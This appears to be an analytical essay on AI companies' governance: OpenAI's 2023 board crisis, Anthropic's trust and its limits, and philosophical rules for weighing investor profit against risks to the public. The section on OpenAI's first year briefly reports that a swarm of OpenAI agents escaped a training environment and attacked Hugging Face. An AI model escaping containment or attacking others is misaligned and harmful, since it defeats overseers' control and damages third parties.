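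If 700 of OpenAI's 750 employees had moved to Microsoft, 93% of the work would have continued there. Assuming the danger depends on how many people do the work and how carelessly they do it, closing OpenAI would have reduced the danger only if the work at Microsoft was less than about 7% more dangerous per person. Microsoft's board would have been in charge, and Microsoft was an ordinary company, with no charter putting humanity first and no caps on what its shareholders could earn.

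Microsoft might have been more careful, however, because it was worth about $2.8 trillion at the time and an accident could have cost its shareholders far more than OpenAI's. In the release example, a company worth that much stops profiting on average from early release once the chance of the accident reaches 1 in 280, while a company worth $86 billion stops profiting only at about 1 in 9. OpenAI's nonprofit board, though, was supposed to be careful even without a financial reason.

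It isn't certain that everyone would have moved to Microsoft, either. Heath reports that Lightcap estimated the cost of paying employees for their OpenAI shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. The lower figure is nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and averages about $33 million for each of the 750 employees. Some of them might have gone to Google or Anthropic instead. The disruption would probably have delayed the next model by some months, which would have had some value, but rivals would have kept working.

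The directors considered another way to end OpenAI's independence. Sutskever testified that over the weekend after the dismissal they held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about the idea, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

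A merger with a developer the directors trusted would have fitted the mission better than a collapse, because it might have kept the research under people who cared about safety. But employees who wouldn't work for the board without Altman probably wouldn't have stayed to work for a competitor.

Based on what is publicly known, Sutskever's "no" was the better answer in November 2023. Toner was right that the mission didn't require OpenAI to survive, but she would have needed a reason to think that, without the company, its work would stop or continue in safer hands.

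### Staff, computers and money

The directors' legal position was about as strong as a board's can be, but it protected them only from investors' votes. They still depended on staff, who could leave; on Microsoft, which could withhold the computing power that OpenAI's models ran on; and on other funders, who could refuse to invest again. Foley & Lardner concluded that lawyers should not confuse legal control with actual power.

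The board needed the staff most, and they had mixed motives. Many were probably loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had treated him. OpenAI also paid its staff partly in shares, which they were about to be able to sell, so they had much the same financial interest as the investors.

The board's silence made this worse. The directors asked employees to give up a popular leader and perhaps a fortune, but explained the decision with only one sentence about candour. Sutskever said he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. A better prepared board could have settled on a successor, shown senior staff its evidence and secured a promise of computing power before it acted. But preparation also carries a risk. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about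 him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

The case is a poor guide to what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. The directors dismissed the chief executive rather than blocking a product, and they never told the staff that a particular model might kill people. Employees who learned that might have reacted very differently, as the July 2026 letter from AI companies' staff suggests. They would also keep their jobs and their chief executive if the board delayed a model. But employees with millions of dollars in shares would still have a reason to doubt test results showing that the model was dangerous, and so would the supplier of the computers.

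## Whether mission-locked structures restrain companies or excuse them

In June 2023 Sam Altman told an interviewer that people shouldn't have to trust any one person at OpenAI. "The board can fire me," he said, and he thought that was important. Five months later the board fired him, and four days after that OpenAI agreed to take him back. Until then, the board's power to fire him had made OpenAI look safer than it was, because the directors couldn't really use that power.

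A mission-locked structure restrains a company if it has led the company to give up money, speed or customers it would otherwise have had. It excuses the company if leaders cite it to win trust, lighter rules or capital when it has never led to such a sacrifice. Gestures that give up little don't count as restraint, because any company can make them. Sacrifices the founders would have made anyway don't count either.

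This test can miss quiet restraint. Managers may drop a reckless plan because they expect the trustees to object, and outsiders would never hear about it. The absence of known interventions is therefore weak evidence that a structure has failed, but it can't be evidence that the structure works.

### Guardians who do too little

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined the term "amoral drift," attributed it to takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains their reasoning. Shareholders may dislike harm to strangers, but each cares about it only to the extent that they feel responsible for it.

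Suppose the board in the release example decides to keep testing, and a bidder offers to buy the company and release the model at once. The bidder shares half of the extra profit with the sellers, about $28 for a woman with 100 shares. Her sale will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If the chance that it does is one in a billion, her sale accounts for $14.20 of the $14.2 billion in expected harm, so she would sell even if she cared about strangers as much as herself. If millions of shareholders reason this way, the bidder gets the company, although most of them would have voted to wait.

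A board that expects a takeover bid may release the model itself to keep the share price up and the bidder away. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price, so a company can drift from its aims even without a bidder. Their remedies include charter provisions that protect the company's aims, shares with unequal votes, and boards that choose their own successors.

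OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted versions of these remedies, and a hostile bidder now has little hope of taking over either company. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that they should have protected themselves against "superstakeholders" instead, meaning employees and business partners who also hold a stake in the company's future profits. AI companies need scarce engineers and enormous computing power, so these people can push a company towards profit without winning a shareholder vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft did so within days.

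Anthropic has acquired more such partners since the chapter appeared. Broadcom supplies it with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay the rent on that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026, Zinner reports. Google bought about $10 billion in shares, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion.

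Investors who can go to court over the trust would be unlikely to do so if the trustees allowed something unsafe but profitable. The chapter also suggests that the trustees' one-year terms may be too short for them to feel like owners. Of the five original trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 and had left by late October.

The theory fits employees less well than suppliers, because some employees have also called for a way to slow AI development.

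Lévesque tests the effect of mission locks by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic, which have them, with Google, the ordinary corporation that owns Google DeepMind. If legal form had much effect, the three should behave differently when money and mission conflict. She concludes that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market", and attributes this to the cost of the work. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so it has to keep investors willing to fund it.

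Her comparison covers only three companies, which differ in their leaders as well as their legal forms. The pressure to raise money could also hide a modest effect of a company's structure. The comparison is strong evidence that a clever charter can't take a company out of the race, but it can't show that Anthropic would have behaved the same way without its trust.

### Guardians who do too much

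Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, agree that people appointed to guard a mission may give way to investors, but think they may also go too far and harm both the investors and the mission. A company can reward a manager for higher profits but has no comparable way to reward someone for benefiting humanity. If the guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can correct them. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have given such people power over investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

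The consumer goods company Unilever agreed to keep a separate board for Ben & Jerry's when it bought the company in 2000. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance, while the board looked after the social mission and the brand's integrity. Nine of the 11 directors chose one another and their successors.

Ben & Jerry's independent board and Unilever kept their disputes private for two decades. In its lawsuit against Unilever, the board said the company had wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 but kept it open after the directors objected. If that is accurate, the mission-locked structure changed a costly decision.

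In 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's decided that its ice cream should not be sold in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. That July, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law doesn't let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in some of these territories, so leaving the territories meant leaving Israel as well. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion, at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their holdings, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, which left the directors unable to stop the sales.

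Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". But they also report that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, so the dispute probably explains only part of the $10 billion. They add that the directors won some concessions when they settled their own lawsuit. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct help for them. The two sides then fought over whether Unilever had kept these promises. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

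Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025. The new parent company imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. This left no independent directors on a board that was supposed to be outside the owner's control. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

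Doing too much would be worse at an AI company. Suppose the guardians in the release example block the model, and the engineers leave in anger for a careless rival, which releases something similar with three times the risk. The investors have lost their money and the public is in more danger than before. Fried and Reiter think the OpenAI board came close to this in 2023, and note that some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start possible competitors. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI's lawyers found that the directors had acted over a loss of trust, not product safety.

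Two failures can't establish how often such boards go wrong, and Fried and Reiter don't say they can, but the details show how a board's power can depend on other people's cooperation. Ben & Jerry's directors could forbid a use of the brand, but Unilever controlled almost everything needed to carry out their decision. OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for his successor. A power to stop one release depends less on cooperation, because the model would stay unreleased even if engineers resigned over the decision.

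### Who can dismiss Anthropic's trustees

Fried and Reiter attribute Anthropic's quieter record partly to a failsafe that lets shareholders overrule the trustees, which they call a "kill switch". They expect the threat alone to keep the trustees reasonable. They also doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really at risk, because most would not want to, and the rest would fear public anger or government action.

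In the release example, however, investors would see a definite delay, a loss of $10 billion and a danger with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing. Many would sincerely call the trustees unreasonable. The kill switch is more likely to save trustees who protect the public from an obvious danger than those who act on a small probability of an enormous one. Fried and Reiter accept that it makes trustees more likely to do too little. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online post by a critic, went further and argued that outsiders couldn't credit the trust with any power while the voting thresholds were secret.

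Since their paper came out in May 2026, the share sale has changed who could use such a power. In May the seven founders each owned a little under 2% of the company, so together they could have blocked the other shareholders only if the required supermajority was above roughly 86%. The founders now control the general vote and, on Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule the trust with the employees' support. The people best placed to remove the trust's powers therefore include the executives it is supposed to watch.

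The trust's power to choose directors is also limited. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that one of the trust's four board seats is "designated." If the trustees name someone to that seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote. Without that seat, the trustees can count on only three of the seven directors.

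Anthropic qualifies for a Nasdaq exemption because the trust controls its board. Daniela Amodei, an executive, could not sit on the nominating committee without that exemption, and the committee can contest the trust's decisions.

The designers never presented the trust as proven. Morley and colleagues described it in 2023 as "a kind of modest experiment" by a company that expected to learn from experience. Founders also have a fair reason not to give five people unlimited power over a company worth $1.5 trillion, as the case of a determined chair at Ben & Jerry's illustrates. But the trust deserves only modest credit until it produces a result.

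### OpenAI's first year under its conditions

*OpenAI Report Card*, by campaigners who had already complained to California's attorney general, grades OpenAI's first year under the conditions the attorneys general set in October 2025. It says the company has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

The Foundation's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the board of the company they supervise. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 raised the number of independent members from one to two, about six weeks before the deadline. Two finance executives who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

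The campaigners also list business deals that could influence the directors. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Directors who own no OpenAI shares can therefore still gain from its spending, and the conditions on safety decisions don't address this, though none of it proves that a deal was bad for OpenAI.

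According to the report card, OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, most recently the Preparedness team, shortly before a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because a company can move the staff elsewhere. Still, the timing reflects poorly on a structure that was supposed to make the company more careful.

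OpenAI can reply, in part, that after the attack it wrote to California's governor asking for a stronger safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. A company that used its nonprofit as a reason to avoid regulation would not have asked for more of it. The campaigners answer that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary.

The public record doesn't show that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has ever used its power to halt a release. The committee may have privately persuaded managers to delay something. Either way, OpenAI has already benefited from it, since the attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring partly because the committee would exist.

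### Promises that gave way to competition

Both companies have loosened their published safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Since February 2026 Anthropic no longer pauses work on a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one as good or better. Fried and Reiter attribute Anthropic's change to competition.

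Anthropic has a serious argument for changing its commitment to pause, which is that pausing alone would put a competitor ahead. But the company knew about competitors when it made the commitment, and a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Its policy required the board to approve such changes in consultation with the trust, so the trustees either agreed to this one or failed to prevent it. If they agreed, they may have had good reasons, but they haven't published them.

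This is the clearest case of amoral drift at Anthropic. The company had promised to make a sacrifice, and as that sacrifice drew closer, it changed the promise through the proper procedure. This didn't require threats from shareholders or greed from directors.

### Money the companies gave up

Companies with these structures have sometimes shown restraint. Anthropic kept its first Claude model off the market in 2022 while OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025 it stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which Dario Amodei later said had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. It has also delayed a major training run by six weeks. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026, after the escape.

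No public evidence links any of these decisions to a mission-locked structure. The trust didn't exist in 2022. The decision to cut off Chinese companies matched views Amodei had long expressed in public. OpenAI's pause followed an embarrassing accident, and companies without such a structure also pause after accidents, as airlines do when they ground planes after a crash.

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the best example of a company accepting losses on principle. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in late February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop them. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop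 using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for businesses tied to hostile foreign powers. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

The contract was worth about five days of Anthropic's revenue at the time, so losing it would have cost the company little. The label was a much greater financial risk because it could drive away customers who also work for the military. Anthropic told the court that it might lose billions of dollars. The decision put that money at risk, and most of the people it protected were not customers.

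Anthropic's structure is much harder to credit for the refusal. Amodei announced it in his own name, and the trustees, who have no authority over strategy, couldn't have ordered it. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation made it safer for the directors to support him, though courts would probably have protected an ordinary company's board too. OpenAI, whose structure gives the mission more formal power, reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said its contract contained similar limits, so the two companies may have disagreed more about how far to trust the government's wording than about principle.

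Anthropic's refusal came in the same week as its weaker pledge on pausing. The company had the same charter, board and trustees for both decisions. Its leaders felt differently about the two issues, and that seems the most likely explanation of both decisions.

### What the structures have won

Mission-locked structures can also help a company raise money. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) that its legal form is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and that the trust exists to help the company balance its goals responsibly. But securities law requires a company to describe how it is governed, and the same cover refers readers to a section on the risks of that governance. Investors who read that section learned that the mission might cost them money, so it would be unfair to call the cover statement an excuse aimed at them.

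Customers, recruits and legislators are easier to mislead because they get the reassuring description without the list of risks. An engineer may take a job at Anthropic, or a senator may consider a testing law less urgent, believing that a trust will stop the company if it goes wrong. Nobody outside the company has yet seen that restraint used.

Anthropic's best defence is that it designed the trust for "key junctures", as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it, and that these may not have come yet. Shah has described the trust's early years as building it from the ground up, including making appointments. That work is useful, and a good trust would not have interfered in every product launch by now.

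The defence would be stronger if the founders and the trustees had ever disagreed in public. The founders chose the structure, so as long as both want the same thing, nobody can tell which of them is restraining the company. Their aims could diverge as soon as next month, over a release worth $10 billion, or when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

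The companies could produce better evidence without waiting for a crisis. OpenAI's committee could publish each year how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long. So could the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, whose members KSL names as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Anthropic's trustees could also report any advice the company rejected, after a delay long enough to protect its secrets. Several years without a delayed release would be hard to interpret, because either a careful company or a weak committee would produce that record. A single case in which the trustees stopped a release the founders wanted would be much clearer evidence.

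## Which duty comes first

The structures at OpenAI and Anthropic determine who can overrule whom, but a safety committee or a group of trustees still needs a rule for ranking duties when it meets. Most proposals are versions of one of these:

1. The consent rule: the non-endangerment duty always wins, unless the people in danger agree to the risk.
2. The threshold rule: the non-endangerment duty wins whenever the danger is above a fixed limit.
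3. The weighing rule: every interest counts, but putting people in danger counts for more than giving others a benefit.
4. The expected-benefit rule: the company should do whatever has the best balance of expected gains over expected harm.
5. The public-authority rule: a government should decide, not the company.

None of the five rules gives investors priority, because investors have no permission to endanger strangers and so can't give it to managers. Investors' gains still matter under most of the rules, and in some cases they settle the decision.

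### Harming people and failing to help them

The usual argument for protecting the people in danger first is that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, supported it by comparing two cases in which one person's death would save five others. The driver of a runaway tram can steer towards five workers or towards one. A judge can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed. Most people would let the driver steer towards the one worker but would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. Foot argues that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge has to choose between injuring one man and failing to help five others, and the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty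 to help them.

Earning money for investors is far from the most urgent way of helping them. Foot points out that people may not commit murder even to feed their own starving children. She also describes merchants who sold cooking oil that they knew was poisonous. They didn't want anyone to die, but their need to earn a living didn't justify the deaths. Executives can stop, unlike the driver of Foot's runaway tram, though those who say that AI is coming anyway may see themselves in his position. Foot also thought that refraining from injuring people is a stricter duty than preventing others from injuring them, so a dangerous rival isn't by itself an excuse for endangering the public.

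The cancer patients are a harder case, because helping them means saving their lives. Foot imagines a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The staff don't want him to die, and his death is no use to them, yet it still seems wrong to make the gas. The early release would save 2,000 patients but cause an expected 1,000 deaths, so it would save only two lives for each one lost, compared with five in Foot's case.

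The comparison isn't exact, because the fumes are certain to kill the sixth patient, while the release has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing anyone. Foot also didn't claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, and she left open what people may do when a great many lives are at stake. Her argument helps show which duty generally carries more weight, but a board also needs to know how much difference the low probability makes.

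### Driving a car also endangers people

An obvious problem with the consent rule is that every driver adds slightly to the danger of everyone who lives near the road, and hardly any of those people have agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that people have rights that nobody may violate for the greater good, but he admitted that risk caused serious trouble for this view. He couldn't find a principled way to decide how large a chance of killing someone must be to violate their rights. If any chance at all does, nobody may drive. The tradition he defended holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Since it sets no minimum harm, it is hard to see why it should set a minimum probability.

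In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether people have a right not to be put at risk. She imagined a man who clears his land by throwing a log onto the highway. A neighbour walking to work sees it in time and isn't hurt. If he infringed her right not to be put at risk, he seems to have infringed the same right of someone in Hong Kong, who might have flown home that day and tripped over the log. Limiting the right to high risks raises the question "how high is high?" Thomson concluded that people have a right not to be harmed, but that someone who plays Russian roulette on a stranger can act wrongly without infringing any right. On her view, the farmer in Peru has no claim of his own against the company unless the accident kills him, but the release would still be wrong on the day it happened if nothing justified the risk.

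One repair is a threshold rule, such as a ban on imposing more than a 1-in-a-million risk of death on any other person. This rule would allow driving and would stop the company from endangering a single city, where each person's risk would be 1 in 1,000. But the company could comply by spreading the danger over more people. If the victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's risk would be 1 in 8 million, and the release would be allowed.

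A limit on each act also doesn't limit the acts' combined risk, a problem Nozick noticed. If ten developers each made four such releases a year, every person's added risk would be 1 in 200,000 a year, five times the limit. The chance of an accident killing a million people would be about 4% a year. A useful threshold therefore has to apply to the chance of the catastrophe, preferably across the whole industry. Any number will look arbitrary, as Nozick complained, but drivers can follow speed limits even though those look arbitrary too.

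Another solution keeps the right not to be put at risk but lets other reasons outweigh it. Suppose a man will die without a drug, and his neighbour, who is away on holiday, has plenty of it. He may take some, although it isn't his and he will owe her for it. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, uses this case to argue that people have a right not to be put at risk, and that the greater the danger, the more good is needed to justify infringing it. A pleasant drive justifies a tiny risk to people near the road. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a badly injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is so dangerous that normally no amount of good would justify it. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, offers a similar solution, in which people have a right not to be exposed to significant risks without sufficient reason and a limited right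 to impose risks on others.

In one of McCarthy's examples, a Sunday drive gives Jones, who lives by the road, a 1-in-a-million chance of dying. That is eight times the risk that the release gives the farmer, but two differences could justify allowing the drive and forbidding the release. The release would cause a thousand expected deaths, compared with a millionth of an expected death from the danger to Jones, and Jones can go for a drive himself.

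### Fair exchanges of risk

Nozick reports a suggestion by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks because each gains the same freedom in return. Nozick thought this somewhat unfair, since children who die in accidents bear the risk but never get to use the freedom. Still, the suggestion explains why driving is acceptable. It doesn't give the company the same permission, because the farmer will never release an AI model and so gets nothing in exchange for the danger.

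In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson built a general rule from this idea. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when other considerations override it. If every risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, all traffic would have to stop, because most pedestrians gain nothing from most drivers. If people could only exchange risks of the same kind, cars would be allowed but factories would not, because someone may live beside one factory and buy the products of another. Hansson therefore lets people exchange different risks across society, as long as the whole arrangement works to each person's advantage.

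He then adds a fairness condition. If one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, the arrangement benefits everybody but is still unjust. His final rule allows exposing people to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits them.

The release can pass the test of advantage but still fail the test of fairness. If early release is worth $2 to each person on Earth, the farmer gains about 22 cents after subtracting the roughly $1.78 official value of his added risk, while the shareholders gain $10 billion. This is close to Hansson's society with two classes. The company could improve its case by sharing more of the gain with the people it endangers, for example through free medical use of the model in poor countries. Hansson doesn't specify how large a share would be fair, so a board would have to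 decide that before it could use his rule.

### Adding up gains and losses

The expected-benefit rule is the easiest to apply. Like the efficiency test in Heath's theory, it permits the release if customers gain more than $4.2 billion from having the model early. The consent rule forbids the release however much customers gain, because the people in danger haven't agreed to it.

Hansson objects that adding up gains and losses ignores who gains and who loses, so a large enough advantage to one person can justify any risk to another.

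Governments still have good reasons to use the method. They can't ask every citizen to approve a road, and when an epidemic breaks out they have to choose between lives and livelihoods for millions of people. In *Trading off Lives and Livelihoods*, Bognar describes cost-benefit analysis as the traditional tool for such choices and argues against philosophers who would replace it with the requirement that a policy be justifiable to each person. Even Hansson accepts that minimising expected deaths works well for something like seat belts. There are so many road accidents that the policy with fewer expected deaths will almost certainly have fewer actual deaths.

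Good and bad luck don't even out for rare disasters. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1-in-10 chance of killing one. The first has half as many expected deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but nobody choosing between them can know which will kill fewer people. A government can reduce this problem by comparing expected deaths across thousands of separate decisions, so that good and bad luck mostly cancel. Hansson thinks some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too big for any number of other decisions to cancel out. The accident in the release example is smaller, but a company would need thousands of similar releases before the average meant much, and the first accident would probably destroy the company.

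### Justifying the risk to each person

The philosopher Johann Frick tried to deal with risk without adding people's gains and losses together. His view is a form of contractualism, which holds that an action is right if it can be justified to every individual. For risky choices, he compares people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the view with one of Frick's cases. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

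If full health is worth 10 to a child, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the safe vaccine is worth 8 and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Frick would choose the risky one, although about 1,000 children will die, because beforehand it is in every child's interest. The numbers are the same in the version of the release example where each of a city's million people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. But the justification doesn't apply there, because the children would otherwise have died of the virus, while the people in the city were safe until the company acted.

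If the danger is spread over the whole world, Frick's method leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that the company should release the model. A pension saver with 100 shares loses $55 if the company waits, and the farmer bears a risk worth $1.78 if it doesn't. On these figures the saver has the stronger complaint. Frick didn't write about cases like this, and he could avoid the result by borrowing Foot's distinction, since the saver misses a gain while the farmer is put in danger, but then Foot's distinction would settle the case rather than his method.

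Rüger's own objection is that Frick's method makes too much depend on ignorance of who will be harmed. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the woman inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will crack and leave 25 people slightly disfigured. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, Frick would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Suppose death is valued at 0, slight disfigurement at 9.5 and being unharmed at 10. Each hostage's prospects are then worth about 9.62 if the villain shoots the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots the others, so Frick's method lets the woman die. Rüger can't see why her death should become acceptable just because the boxes are opaque.

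A company could exploit this by not finding out whom its model endangers, since every individual's complaint is weaker as long as the victim could be anyone. Frick limits this by excusing ignorance only if learning more would be a greater burden than people could reasonably expect others to bear. The directors and the farmer would disagree about whether six months of testing at a cost of $10 billion is above that limit.

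Frick also concedes that numbers matter. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than spend the money on cutting the risk of death for 100 others from 3% to 1%, although the safety work would be expected to save two lives. If there were 1,000 other miners and 20 expected deaths, he thinks the rescue would go too far. If 20 expected deaths can outweigh an individual's strongest claim, 1,000 expected deaths can certainly outweigh a pension saver's $55. This brings his view close to the weighing rule, which considers both the strength of each person's claim and the number of people.

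### Paying for the danger

Some philosophers would let companies impose risks if they compensate people for them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that useful but risky activities require compensation for the people they harm, and that views like Frick's often can't explain why. Nozick considered three policies for a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates everyone harmed, or allow it if that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

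Paying everyone exposed to the release would cost more than the early profit, even before the expense of sending $1.78 to each of eight billion people. Paying only the victims' families might cost less, but it would not compensate the victims, who would be dead. Nozick's ingenious answer was that people could sell in advance the right to the payment their estate would receive, and spend the money while alive. If the company could pay the full $14.2 million for each death, the farmer's right would be worth up to $1.78. But a company worth $1.5 trillion could pay only $1.5 million for each of a million deaths, so his right would be worth about 19 cents. The company would be imposing a risk valued at $1.78 on him and compensating him for about a tenth of it.

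Forbidding the release is therefore the policy that fits best, and Nozick's reasoning suggests that the public wouldn't owe investors compensation for it. He thought that people stopped from doing something ordinary and important for the sake of others' safety, such as an epileptic who may not drive, should sometimes receive compensation. But he asked whether residents must compensate a manufacturer for the loss he suffers when they stop him using a dangerous process, and answered, "Surely not." A manufacturer who can't use his most profitable method isn't worse off than people normally are. Nozick was so protective of property that his answer strongly supports the view that the endangered public hasn't taken the $10 billion of missed profit from investors.

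### When investors could come first

The table applies four of the rules to variations on the release example. It uses invented figures for the threshold, a 1-in-a-million chance of mass death, and for the weighing rule, which counts harm to the people endangered ten times as heavily as gains to others.

| Situation | Consent | Threshold | Weighing | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
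| Customers also gain $5 billion | Wait | Wait | Wait | Release |
| Early release also saves 2,000 patients | Wait | Wait | Wait | Release |
| Early release also saves 20,000 patients | Wait | Wait | Release | Release |
| Chance of the accident is 1 in 10 million | Wait | Release | Release | Release |

Investors' money matters most in the last row, where the official method values the expected toll at $1.42 million. Even if harm counted a thousand times as heavily as profit, the total would be $1.42 billion against $10 billion. Only the consent rule still requires the company to wait, and in this case the rule seems as unreasonable as a ban on Sunday driving. The duty to investors can properly come first when the danger is this small, provided the estimate is sound and other developers aren't adding many more risks of the same size.

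The range between those two probabilities is wide. If harm is counted ten times, the original release becomes acceptable once the chance of an accident falls below 1 in 14,200. If it is counted a hundred times, the chance must fall below 1 in 142,000. No theory gives the right multiple, and any estimate of the danger will be rough. A board that used the weighing rule would need a high multiple to allow for its own errors, so it would behave much as it would under a strict threshold.

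If the patients' lives justify the release, the directors don't need to appeal to the investors' interests. People can reasonably disagree about whether saving 20,000 patients is enough. Under the threshold rule, the company lets 20 people die for every expected death it avoids, and Foot left open the possibility of exceptions when the numbers are that large. But the directors should first look for a way to help the patients without endangering everyone else. They could give the model only to cancer researchers, under supervision, while the tests continue. If they rejected that option because a general release would earn more, helping the patients wouldn't be their real reason for the release.

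### Decisions that boards cannot settle

Nozick observed that mining and railways can be as dangerous to a passer-by as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. People allow mines and trains but forbid the game because only the mines and trains are valuable enough to justify the risk. Somebody has to make that judgement, and Nozick admitted that nobody would be entitled to make it in a world without government.

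Weeks after OpenAI took Altman back, Tallarita wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that even the most creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute" for public governance of catastrophic risks. According to Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, he warned that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He also argued that independence from investors and executives is not enough, because independent directors may still have no particular reason to pursue a social goal. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman included several AI experts, and Tallarita suggested that they may have been too close to the developers' view of the risks. The business figures who replaced them might have the same problem.

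Strine reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. He argues that society created both AI and limited liability, so it should decide how far companies may use them. He compares competition to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. He would begin with strict liability, which means that a company pays for the harm its AI causes without the victims having to prove carelessness. Later, companies might be allowed to defend themselves with reliable evidence that their AI was safe, but not by saying that they didn't understand how it works.

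Strict liability would do less for the million people in the release example than for someone hit by a driverless car, because the company couldn't pay for most of the deaths. Strine's other proposals matter more for catastrophes. He wants companies to prove that their AI is safer than human judgement alone, and he wants countries to cooperate, since a dangerous system can do harm far from where its owner is registered. He would also require a large majority of shareholders to approve any plan for corporate political spending, to make it harder for companies to buy the rules they prefer.

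But a government that takes over the decision still has to choose which rule to use. An American agency that relied on cost-benefit analysis would apply the expected-benefit rule. It would also answer to American voters, so its permission would mean little to the farmer in Peru. The best argument for public authority is that an agency doesn't keep the $10 billion, can make every developer wait at once, and has to defend its reasons to people outside the company.

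The directors also have to act before any such agency exists. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help "in the transitional phase", and Strine expects boards to put obeying the law and treating people ethically ahead of profit. If a company says the public should decide but releases the model in the meantime, it has made the decision itself. If it waits, a government can still allow the release six months later, but no government could reverse an accident caused by the release.

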